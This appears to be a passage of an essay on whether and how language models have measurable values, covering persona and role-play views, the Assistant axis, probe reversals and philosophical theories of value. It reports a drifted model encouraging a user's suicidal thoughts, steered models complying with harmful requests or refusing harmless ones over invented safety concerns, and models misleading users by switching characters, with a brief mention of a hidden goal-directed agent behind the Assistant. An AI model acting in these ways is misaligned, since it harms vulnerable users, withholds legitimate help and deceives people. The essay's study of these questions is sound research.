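Marks and his co-authors build on earlier role-play accounts, including a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. Beckmann and Butlin describe that approach as treating a model as able to play many different characters, and some readers may conclude that no individual is there to have values. Shanahan has also considered systems that play a distribution of characters at once. If a model does this, repeated answers to a survey item may come from different characters, and the average answer may not describe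 any of them.

Another possibility is that a single agent with its own goals is behind all the characters. This agent is usually called the shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. The Assistant's reports and choices could then agree perfectly without revealing the agent's goals. At the opposite extreme, the network could be like an operating system that runs the characters but has no goals of its own.

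Marks and colleagues also describe a position in between, in which the network has learned when to switch characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads users although neither character lies. A gap between stated and revealed preferences could arise the same way if a survey brings out one character and a decision brings out another.

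One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the version without assistant training typically gave each outcome about 50%.

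A hidden agent with the same preferences as the Assistant would explain this, but so would the Assistant's traits carrying over into everything the network writes. Other observations are evidence against a hidden agent with strong goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, as a plain text predictor might. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences underlying the characters they studied and found no clear sign of one. This second finding is weak evidence, because an agent that played every part faithfully would leave little trace in the characters' choices.

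### What counts as one individual?

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because different servers may process successive parts of one conversation, and one chip may process many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer three other candidates, two of which depend on the character, or persona.

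| Candidate | What would have the values | Two separate conversations with the Assistant | One conversation that drifts from the Assistant to another persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | A conversation, even if it switches between models | Two individuals | One individual |
| Virtual instance | One model's part in one conversation | Two individuals | One individual |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Two individuals | Two individuals |
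| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind a persona, in every conversation | One individual | Two individuals |

Beckmann and Butlin's case for the virtual instance relies on information that the network stores while it processes a conversation. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the stored plan, and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models replaces one mind with another, while Chalmers does not.

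One advantage of the instance-persona view is that each individual has coherent values. The case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, raises an objection. People generally regard him as the same person before and after the accident, partly because he kept his memories. A new persona in the same conversation also keeps access to what came before, so it may be the same individual as the previous persona.

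A user who loses an account and then gets the model to produce the same character again might say they had found the character. The model-persona view fits that description. But the two conversations share no memories, and the character could hold beliefs in one that contradict its beliefs in the other.

Researchers usually collect questionnaire answers and choices in separate conversations, so on every view in the table except the last, they are comparing different individuals. The comparison can still be valid, because separate runs of the same character should have much the same dispositions. A change of character between runs is a more serious problem. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge as user and model each try to predict the other, so the user's messages may shape the character as much as the system prompt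 does.

### How firmly a model stays in character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and collected 1,200 answers per role from five prompts and 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that fit it. In all three models, the direction along which the roles varied most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers then defined the Assistant axis as

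a = mean(h, default Assistant) − mean(h, other roles)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to lose their identity. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Models also moved along the axis without steering. Simulated users held 100 conversations with each model on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

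Drift away from the Assistant character could affect any comparison between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices. Demands that a model reflect on its own nature were among the messages that caused drift, while well-defined tasks kept it in the Assistant character. Questionnaire items are about the model itself, whereas splitting a bonus is a well-defined task, so the two might bring out slightly different characters even if neither prompt mentions one. The effect may be small, because a survey item is much milder than the messages that caused drift, such as a user accusing the model of still performing its training.

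A researcher could check for this by comparing the model's position on the axis in the two tasks, but different characters can have the same position. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to limit drift, called activation capping. If v is the Assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, then

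h′ = h − min(v · h − τ, 0) v

With τ at 5, an activation at position 2 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays at 7. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, while scores on four capability tests stayed about the same. A researcher could apply the same cap during the survey and the choice. If a gap between them then disappeared, drift would be a plausible cause, although the cap might also change the answers in other ways.

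### When a probe's reading reverses

A probe can also give opposite readings for the same statement at different points in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in. They trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate true answers from false ones. For each question, they calculated

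margin = score(true answer) − score(false answer)

and added up the margins. A negative total means that the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. The margin became negative on new questions, and a direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. These directions might only track which answer the model currently treats as the right one to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the factuality probe's training data, still labelled by whether the answers were true, so that the probe had to work in both settings.

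Even the improved probe's readings reversed in longer conversations. In one script, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, false answers about these subjects scored as more factual than true ones, while true answers to basic science questions still scored higher than false ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. Gemma hadn't written this conversation, so processing the script was enough to change the readings.

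In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role play better than a change in the model's beliefs. The rapid switching supports their view, because an agent that had been persuaded wouldn't normally change its mind with every turn.

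There is less evidence for values than for facts. Lampinen and colleagues tested the ethics direction only on opposite day, without the correction they made for factuality, and they used only a few conversations overall. Still, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also gave different readings when the character changed.

The effect of steering can also reverse. One direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty conversation, but less likely after the chakra script. Its effect on questions about consciousness was much the same in an empty conversation as after a separate conversation about the model's own consciousness. A probe or steering vector that works in an empty conversation may therefore fail in a long one, so researchers have to check it in the context where they plan to use it.

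### The same-context condition

A difference among a model's survey answer, choice and probe reading should count as a gap only if all three come from the same character in the same context. The system prompt and earlier messages should therefore match, and the researcher should have tested the probe in similar conversations.

Researchers should also induce the character in the same way each time, because one name can refer to two different characters. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. They report that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model made to adopt the character more deeply does not.

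Gu, Wang and Han's dating questions don't keep the character the same. GPT-4.1 first gave a general answer about looks and money with no character assigned, then chose a partner as Peter or Kate. Any mismatch between the two answers may show only that the model predicts Peter would want something the Assistant wouldn't.

In a hypothetical version that meets the condition, a manager has been discussing pay with the Assistant, and a researcher makes three copies of the conversation to test separately. In the first, the researcher asks the model how important equal pay is to it. In the second, the model has to divide the $1,000 bonus. In the third, the researcher adds no new message and applies an equality probe, already tested on similar conversations, to the Assistant's last response. If the model strongly endorses equal pay but splits the bonus $700 to $300, and its position on the Assistant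 axis is similar in both answers, the more likely explanation is a gap within one character.

The match cannot be exact, because a survey question and a prompt for a decision are different messages, and the latest message strongly affects the model's position. A researcher can reduce the difference by wording the two messages similarly, and repeat the comparison with several wordings to see whether the gap persists.

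A mismatch between two characters can still be dangerous. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The danger to a real user would be the same whichever character was speaking. But the distinction matters to developers, because keeping the model in character may fix this problem, while a gap between the Assistant's own stated values and its preferences would require changing the Assistant.

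## Which measurement, if any, should count as the system's values?

Suppose a researcher runs the matched version of the bonus experiment, with one character and one conversation, and the results still disagree. The model strongly endorses equal pay, divides the money $700 and $300, and gets a middling score on the equality probe. More measurements of the same kinds won't show whether the model values equality, because that depends on what a value is. Philosophers have no agreed answer even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) points out that they disagree about whether wanting water and desiring knowledge are the same state of mind as seemingly similar ones, such as preferring mangoes to peaches or wishing never to have been born.

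### Values as what a model chooses

Samuelson's theory requires only that choices be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they shouldn't buy the second at prices where they could still afford the first. When choices meet conditions like this, an economist can describe the shopper as maximising something without asking what goes on in the shopper's head.

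Inferring values from choices is attractive for language models, since nobody agrees on what goes on inside them. A model's choices also affect other people more than its statements do. A hospital that uses an assistant needs to know whether it will disclose a patient's records, and cares much less whether it praises privacy. Larger models also seem consistent enough for this method, since Mazeika and colleagues found very few cycles in their choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

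A choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Amartya Sen had pointed out in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people may also follow a code of conduct instead of their preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they stay silent because they think they ought to, they act as though each cared about the other's sentence, even if neither does.

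A model's beliefs could mislead a researcher about its values in the bonus case. In a hypothetical example, a model values an equal split at 10 and the departure of the harder-working employee at −30. It believes this employee has a 50% chance of leaving after an equal split and a 10% chance after an unequal one. The equal split is then worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the unequal split 0 − 3 = −3, so the model picks the unequal one. If it put the first probability at 20%, the equal split would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the model would pick that instead, even though it valued equality no more than before. Sen's problem also arises, since a model may award $700 only because it has learned that managers are supposed to reward effort.

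Defenders of the choice view can reply that researchers control the prompt. Researchers can state that both employees will stay, vary the stated consequences over many choices, and fit beliefs and utilities together. Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how to recover both from a rich enough set of choices between bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that such methods carry over to language models. A person who bets a dollar on rain gets the dollar if it rains, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Varying the consequences is still useful for ruling out particular explanations of a choice, such as an expectation that an employee will leave, but it can't make the choice a pure measure of preference.

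### Values as what a model endorses

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. The player sees no value in doing this, yet the desire might move him. Watson therefore separates what moves people to act from what they value. He says their values are the principles that they would say define a good life when they are calm and honest with themselves.

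On this view, the model can endorse equal pay despite the $700, just as a person can hold a value and sometimes fail to act on it. Some theories of welfare rely on a similar distinction. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many philosophers who think that welfare consists in satisfied desires exclude certain compulsions, so an AI system could have desires but lack the genuine ones that count toward welfare. Reports also cover more cases than choices do, because one stated principle can apply to cases no researcher has thought to test.

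But Watson is describing someone whose evaluations of their options at least sometimes guide what they do. It is doubtful that a model's questionnaire answers meet this condition. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models do better work when something they say they prefer depends on it. Telling them to try harder improved the output in all four tasks, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved their essays and grant abstracts. Making a preferred outcome depend on the work didn't seem to improve it, although the researchers placed these outcomes in a competition, which may have obscured the stakes.

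Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that answers "very much like me" isn't reporting anything. Their argument depends on a disputed theory of meaning. One reply they consider is that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from the community that uses it.

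The better reply to both objections is that some reports guide behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted, it also behaved better when it wasn't interrupted. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could describe their newly trained preferences with some accuracy. A defender can restrict the view to reports like these. That seems right, but researchers then need to examine the model's choices or activations to find out which reports qualify, so a questionnaire can't establish a model's values by itself.

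### Values as an internal state with the right role

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that, on many philosophical views, a desire is an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, perhaps with some further functions. It credits this account to Patrick Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI*. According to a summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the chapter weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. One reason to take the idea seriously is that developers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, and similar kinds of learning are associated with desires in people and animals.

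An internal state could explain why a model's report differs from its choice. For instance, the model might represent the equal split as better but follow a rule about rewarding effort. Researchers also have better access to a model than to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can inspect every activation, alter one, and start again with the model's memory wiped.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet, to some degree, to count as a belief. The last column of the table adapts them to preferences.

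| Standard | Belief | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Readings predict choices that played no part in the fitting |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite readings, and rewording changes nothing | Rankings contain no cycles, and rewording an option changes nothing |
| Uniformity | One decoding rule works for cities, numbers and people | One decoding rule works for poems, maths problems and bonuses |
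| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing the representation changes the choice as expected |

The adaptation fails in one important respect, because researchers have no independent facts to check decoded preferences against. They can check decoded beliefs against facts that hold whatever a model outputs, such as Paris being in France, but for preferences they have to use the model's own choices or reports.

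Even when researchers know the correct answers, a probe can learn the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method for decoding beliefs that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. A preference probe could similarly find which tasks the model does well, or which ones its developers rewarded.

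Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that probes are too coarse to identify an attitude. For example, a probe may not distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Both states guide action, apply across topics and have to be fairly coherent. Telling them apart requires watching behaviour in many settings to see how they respond when the evidence or the stakes change. The same is needed to tell whether a system wants an outcome or treats it as the expected one. Butlin also points out in *Directive Content* (2020) that nobody has settled what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as valuable.

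Interventions answer part of this objection by showing what else a representation affects. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma with the preference vector while it responded to ordinary requests. Adding the vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. When they subtracted it over the words of an ethically unobjectionable business request, Gemma raised an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes earlier experiments in which steering with a direction trained on choices also moved Gemma's stated ratings of tasks from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

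A state that affects choices, refusals, ethical warnings and ratings has something like the broad role of a desire. But the ratings changed only when the researchers steered at the start of the model's turn or while it was writing. Steering on the words of the task, which is how they changed the model's choices, had no noticeable effect on the ratings. All of these findings are also about how the model behaves under steering, so Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to determine how we interpret an internal state, even if the state then helps to explain the behaviour.

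### Values as the best interpretation of the whole pattern

Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance makes behaviour fundamental. Having beliefs and desires means being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent that has them. A chess player predicts a program's next move by assuming that it wants to save its queen, since working through the code or electronics would take far too long. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that knowing about graphics cards and network layers is likewise little help in prompting a language model.

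Philosophers call this family of views interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to ChatGPT, treating each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires.

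For an interpretationist, the questionnaire, the bonus and the probe are only evidence of the model's values. The right attribution is the one that makes the most sense of all the evidence together. In the bonus case, the model might favour equal treatment but think pay should reflect effort. Its answer and its choice would then be consistent, leaving no gap to explain.

One worry is that an ingenious interpreter can make sense of anything. The same results also fit a model that values equal pay but expects the harder-working employee to leave, and a model that cares about neither and imitates a typical manager. Behaviour may also be too disorganised to support any interpretation, a problem Goldstein and Levinstein take seriously in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein find it easier to attribute beliefs and desires to models on the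 basis of internal representations, because models produce little behaviour to interpret but their internals are completely accessible.

New cases can separate some of the rival interpretations. If the prompt guarantees that both employees will stay and the model now splits the bonus equally, the risk of losing one of them becomes the better explanation for the earlier unequal split. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) also gives a way to reject interpretations that explain nothing. He argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one.

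Suppose a model makes 1,000 choices between two actions that express different values, drawn from a list of 16. Recording each choice separately takes 1,000 bits. A ranking of the 16 values takes about 44 bits. If the ranking predicts 90% of the choices, recording its errors takes about 469 more bits, for a total of 513. If it predicts only 55%, recording the errors takes about 993 bits, and the total of 1,037 is more than recording the choices directly. In that case the model may still have values, but this ranking doesn't describe them.

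### No determinate values to find

Perhaps many models are like the second one. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers, some models gave them in nearly every dilemma, and when Khan and colleagues did the same, GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared. On this view, no measurement can reveal whether such a model really puts privacy above care, because it doesn't rank them until a prompt forces it to choose.

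People sometimes behave this way too. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Psychologists have since argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked influences the result.

Other work gives broader reasons to doubt that models have values. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something, and that it is hard to say what would give a model a reason to reply. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that minds may require a kind of caring that builds up from many small parts, as it does in living things. The paper doesn't rule out artificial minds, since a machine could in principle be organised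 the same way.

But the evidence for instability comes mainly from comparisons between options of similar value. No study has found an assistant that is undecided between options as different as formatting a table and helping someone defraud the elderly. In the early experiments on Gemma, utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results likewise don't show that people have no preferences, since almost everyone would rather win than lose.

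Someone who denies that models have determinate values can accept this and make a narrower claim. A model may have a partial ranking, in which some outcomes clearly come above others but many pairs have no order. A partial ranking fits the evidence better than a complete ranking or none. A good measurement would therefore show which pairs have no order, which a forced choice or a ten-place list hides.

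### Why a probe is not an independent witness

Values decoded from a model's activations are never a fully separate third measurement for resolving disagreements between its reports and its choices. A probe has to learn from labels, and the labels come from the sources in dispute. Gilg and colleagues took theirs from choices, Ren and colleagues from models' reports of happiness, and Han and colleagues from GPT-4o-mini's judgements of texts. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, but people or language models still have to name their features.

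The problem is clearest for a probe trained on choices. Suppose a model tends to pick maths problems over emails. A researcher fits utilities to these choices, trains a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations, finds that it scores maths problems higher, and concludes that the activations confirm the preference. If the model had picked emails, the same procedure would have produced a probe that scored emails higher. The probe would have matched the choices either way, so the match is no evidence that they reflect a preference.

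A little algebra shows what the probe inherits. Write the fitted utility of a task as

u = v + a

where v is how much the model favours the task and a is an artefact, such as a habit of picking tasks with short descriptions. If the activations contain both, the probe that best predicts u will learn v + a. It can then correlate perfectly with the choices. But if v and a vary equally and independently, its correlation with v is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. Testing the probe on new tasks doesn't reveal this, because the new tasks have the same artefact.

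Refusals may be an artefact of this kind. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* repeated the procedure on GPT-OSS 120B, which refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, and this probably distorted the fitted utilities. A probe trained on those utilities learns the distortion and can't correct it, because training treats a high score for a request the model never picks as an error in the probe.

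The choice of tasks also affects the preference vector, even when the preferences themselves change little. Gilg and colleagues removed each of their five sources of tasks in turn and refitted the utilities and the preference vector. When they removed Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the utilities of the remaining tasks correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, but the new preference vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the old one.

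A probe adds evidence when it succeeds at something its labels couldn't guarantee. In the early experiments, prompts about loving or hating cheese and other subjects changed Gemma's choices so much that the new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. The probe had learned only from the old choices, yet its scores correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities. Steering also provides such evidence, because the probe's training doesn't guarantee that the model's choices will follow the direction when a researcher changes it.

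Comparing the probe with a text encoder also helps, though Gilg and colleagues' encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did when both readings were taken at the end of the user's message. This comparison isn't clean, because the encoder also learned from the model's utilities and may have picked up some evaluative information of its own.

### What a natural, measurable value would require

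Researchers could try to avoid these disputes by showing that a model's values are grounded in natural, measurable features. They would need a feature that exists regardless of what they call it, and an instrument that measures that feature and little else.

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps with the first requirement. He describes a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Members of a species share a body plan, a diet and a way of courting because they interbreed and have common ancestors. An individual can lack one of these properties and still belong to the species.

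By this standard, a model that values equality should endorse equal treatment, choose it when that means giving up something else, notice unequal treatment without prompting, and resist instructions to discriminate. A few exceptions wouldn't matter, but these tendencies should rise and fall together because of a shared mechanism. Kocielnik and colleagues could change reports and gambles separately, which counts against such a cluster for risk-taking. Gilg and colleagues' steering results give some support for a cluster in Gemma, but the shared mechanism seems to be a general representation of something as favourable, which isn't one of the values on Schwartz's circle. If models have natural clusters, they may not match the human categories.

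The second requirement is what psychologists call construct validity. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for qualities, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. A researcher states how the quality should relate to other qualities and to behaviour, then checks those predictions. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong. For example, a questionnaire on equality should predict how models divide money among people who did the same work, and should be less predictive of how they divide it when one person did more.

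In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a practical check called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores with one another. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and they should agree more closely than scores for different traits do, even when those are measured by the same method.

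The table applies this to two values and three methods. All the numbers are invented, and each is a correlation across 100 models. The first two cases use a probe trained on labelled texts, and the third uses one trained on the models' choices.

| Scores compared | Convergence | Failure | Probe trained on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care: questionnaire and choices | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Care: questionnaire and probe | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
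| Care: choices and probe | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Fairness: questionnaire and choices | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Fairness: questionnaire and probe | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fairness: choices and probe | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Care and fairness, both by questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Care and fairness, both by choices | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Care and fairness, both by probe | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
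| Care by one method, fairness by another | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

In the first case, a model that scores high on care by one method tends to score high on care by the others, and its fairness score predicts those care scores much less well. The methods seem to measure two distinct values. In the second case, a model's care score by one method barely predicts its care score by another, but closely predicts its fairness score by the same method. Each method mostly measures something the others don't, which for the questionnaire could be a tendency to rate everything highly.

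In the third case, the probe and the choices agree at 0.85, but the probe was trained on the choices, so this is closer to measuring the same thing twice than to partial success. Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as independent as possible for this reason. Only agreement with the questionnaire would be informative, and there is hardly any.

Nobody seems to have filled in such a table for real models, and the nearest results are discouraging. In Song and colleagues' study, models' answers to two versions of one questionnaire matched each other much better than they matched the models' everyday responses.

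### Scoring the measurements

These arguments suggest five criteria for counting a measurement as evidence of a model's values:

- It should predict choices that the researcher didn't use to construct it.
- Changing what it measures should change the model's choices.
- It should give similar results when the wording, language or conversation changes in ways that shouldn't matter.
- Other versions of the measurement that fit equally well should lead to the same answer.
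- It should outperform a baseline that has only the text to go on and no access to the particular model.

In the table, "text-trained vectors" are directions that researchers derived from texts labelled by value or moral foundation. The last column covers Gilg and colleagues' preference vector.

| Criterion | Reports | Choices | Text-trained vectors | Preference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts new choices | Poor: Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.04 with behaviour | Good: Mazeika and colleagues' utilities predicted left-out comparisons | Little tested | Good: correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 with the utilities of new tasks |
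| Causal effect | Mixed: ethical statements affected behaviour after training, but steering self-reports didn't change gambling | Not applicable, because utilities only summarise choices | Partial: Han and colleagues' power vector increased power-seeking in games | Strong in Gemma, weak in Qwen |
| Stable across contexts | Poor: Shen and colleagues changed answers by relabelling options | Mixed: GPT-4o's utilities held up in seven languages, but its country ranking vanished with a neutral option | Poor: Reblitz-Richardson's directions differed greatly between sets of texts | Partial: it followed prompted tastes, but correlated at only 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities |
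| Unique | Poor: Rozen and colleagues drew many profiles from one model | Good within one format, where only the zero point and scale are arbitrary | Poor: altered vectors steered models equally well | Poor: further probes worked nearly as well after removal of the first direction |
| Beats a text-only baseline | Poor: questions about AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well | Partly: a text encoder predicts much of the utilities, but not all | Unclear: embeddings of questionnaire items already recover Schwartz's dimensions | Modest: it did better on new topics, but not in every test |

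Choices are the best measurement overall, and reports are the worst. Choices are the most reasonable starting point for anyone who has to rely on a single measurement, provided the study allows neutral answers and varies the stated consequences. The preference vector adds causal evidence that choices can't provide, but that evidence covers only one model, and the vector depends on choices for its labels.

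No column is good enough on its own to count as a model's values. This favours the interpretationist's answer, but only for the parts of a ranking that stay the same when the format changes. In the bonus case, a researcher could say that the model favours rewarding effort if it still does so after the prompt rules out other motives. Whether it also values equality would depend on how it divides money between two people who did the same work. The probe's middling score shouldn't change either conclusion until someone shows that the direction affects how the model divides money.
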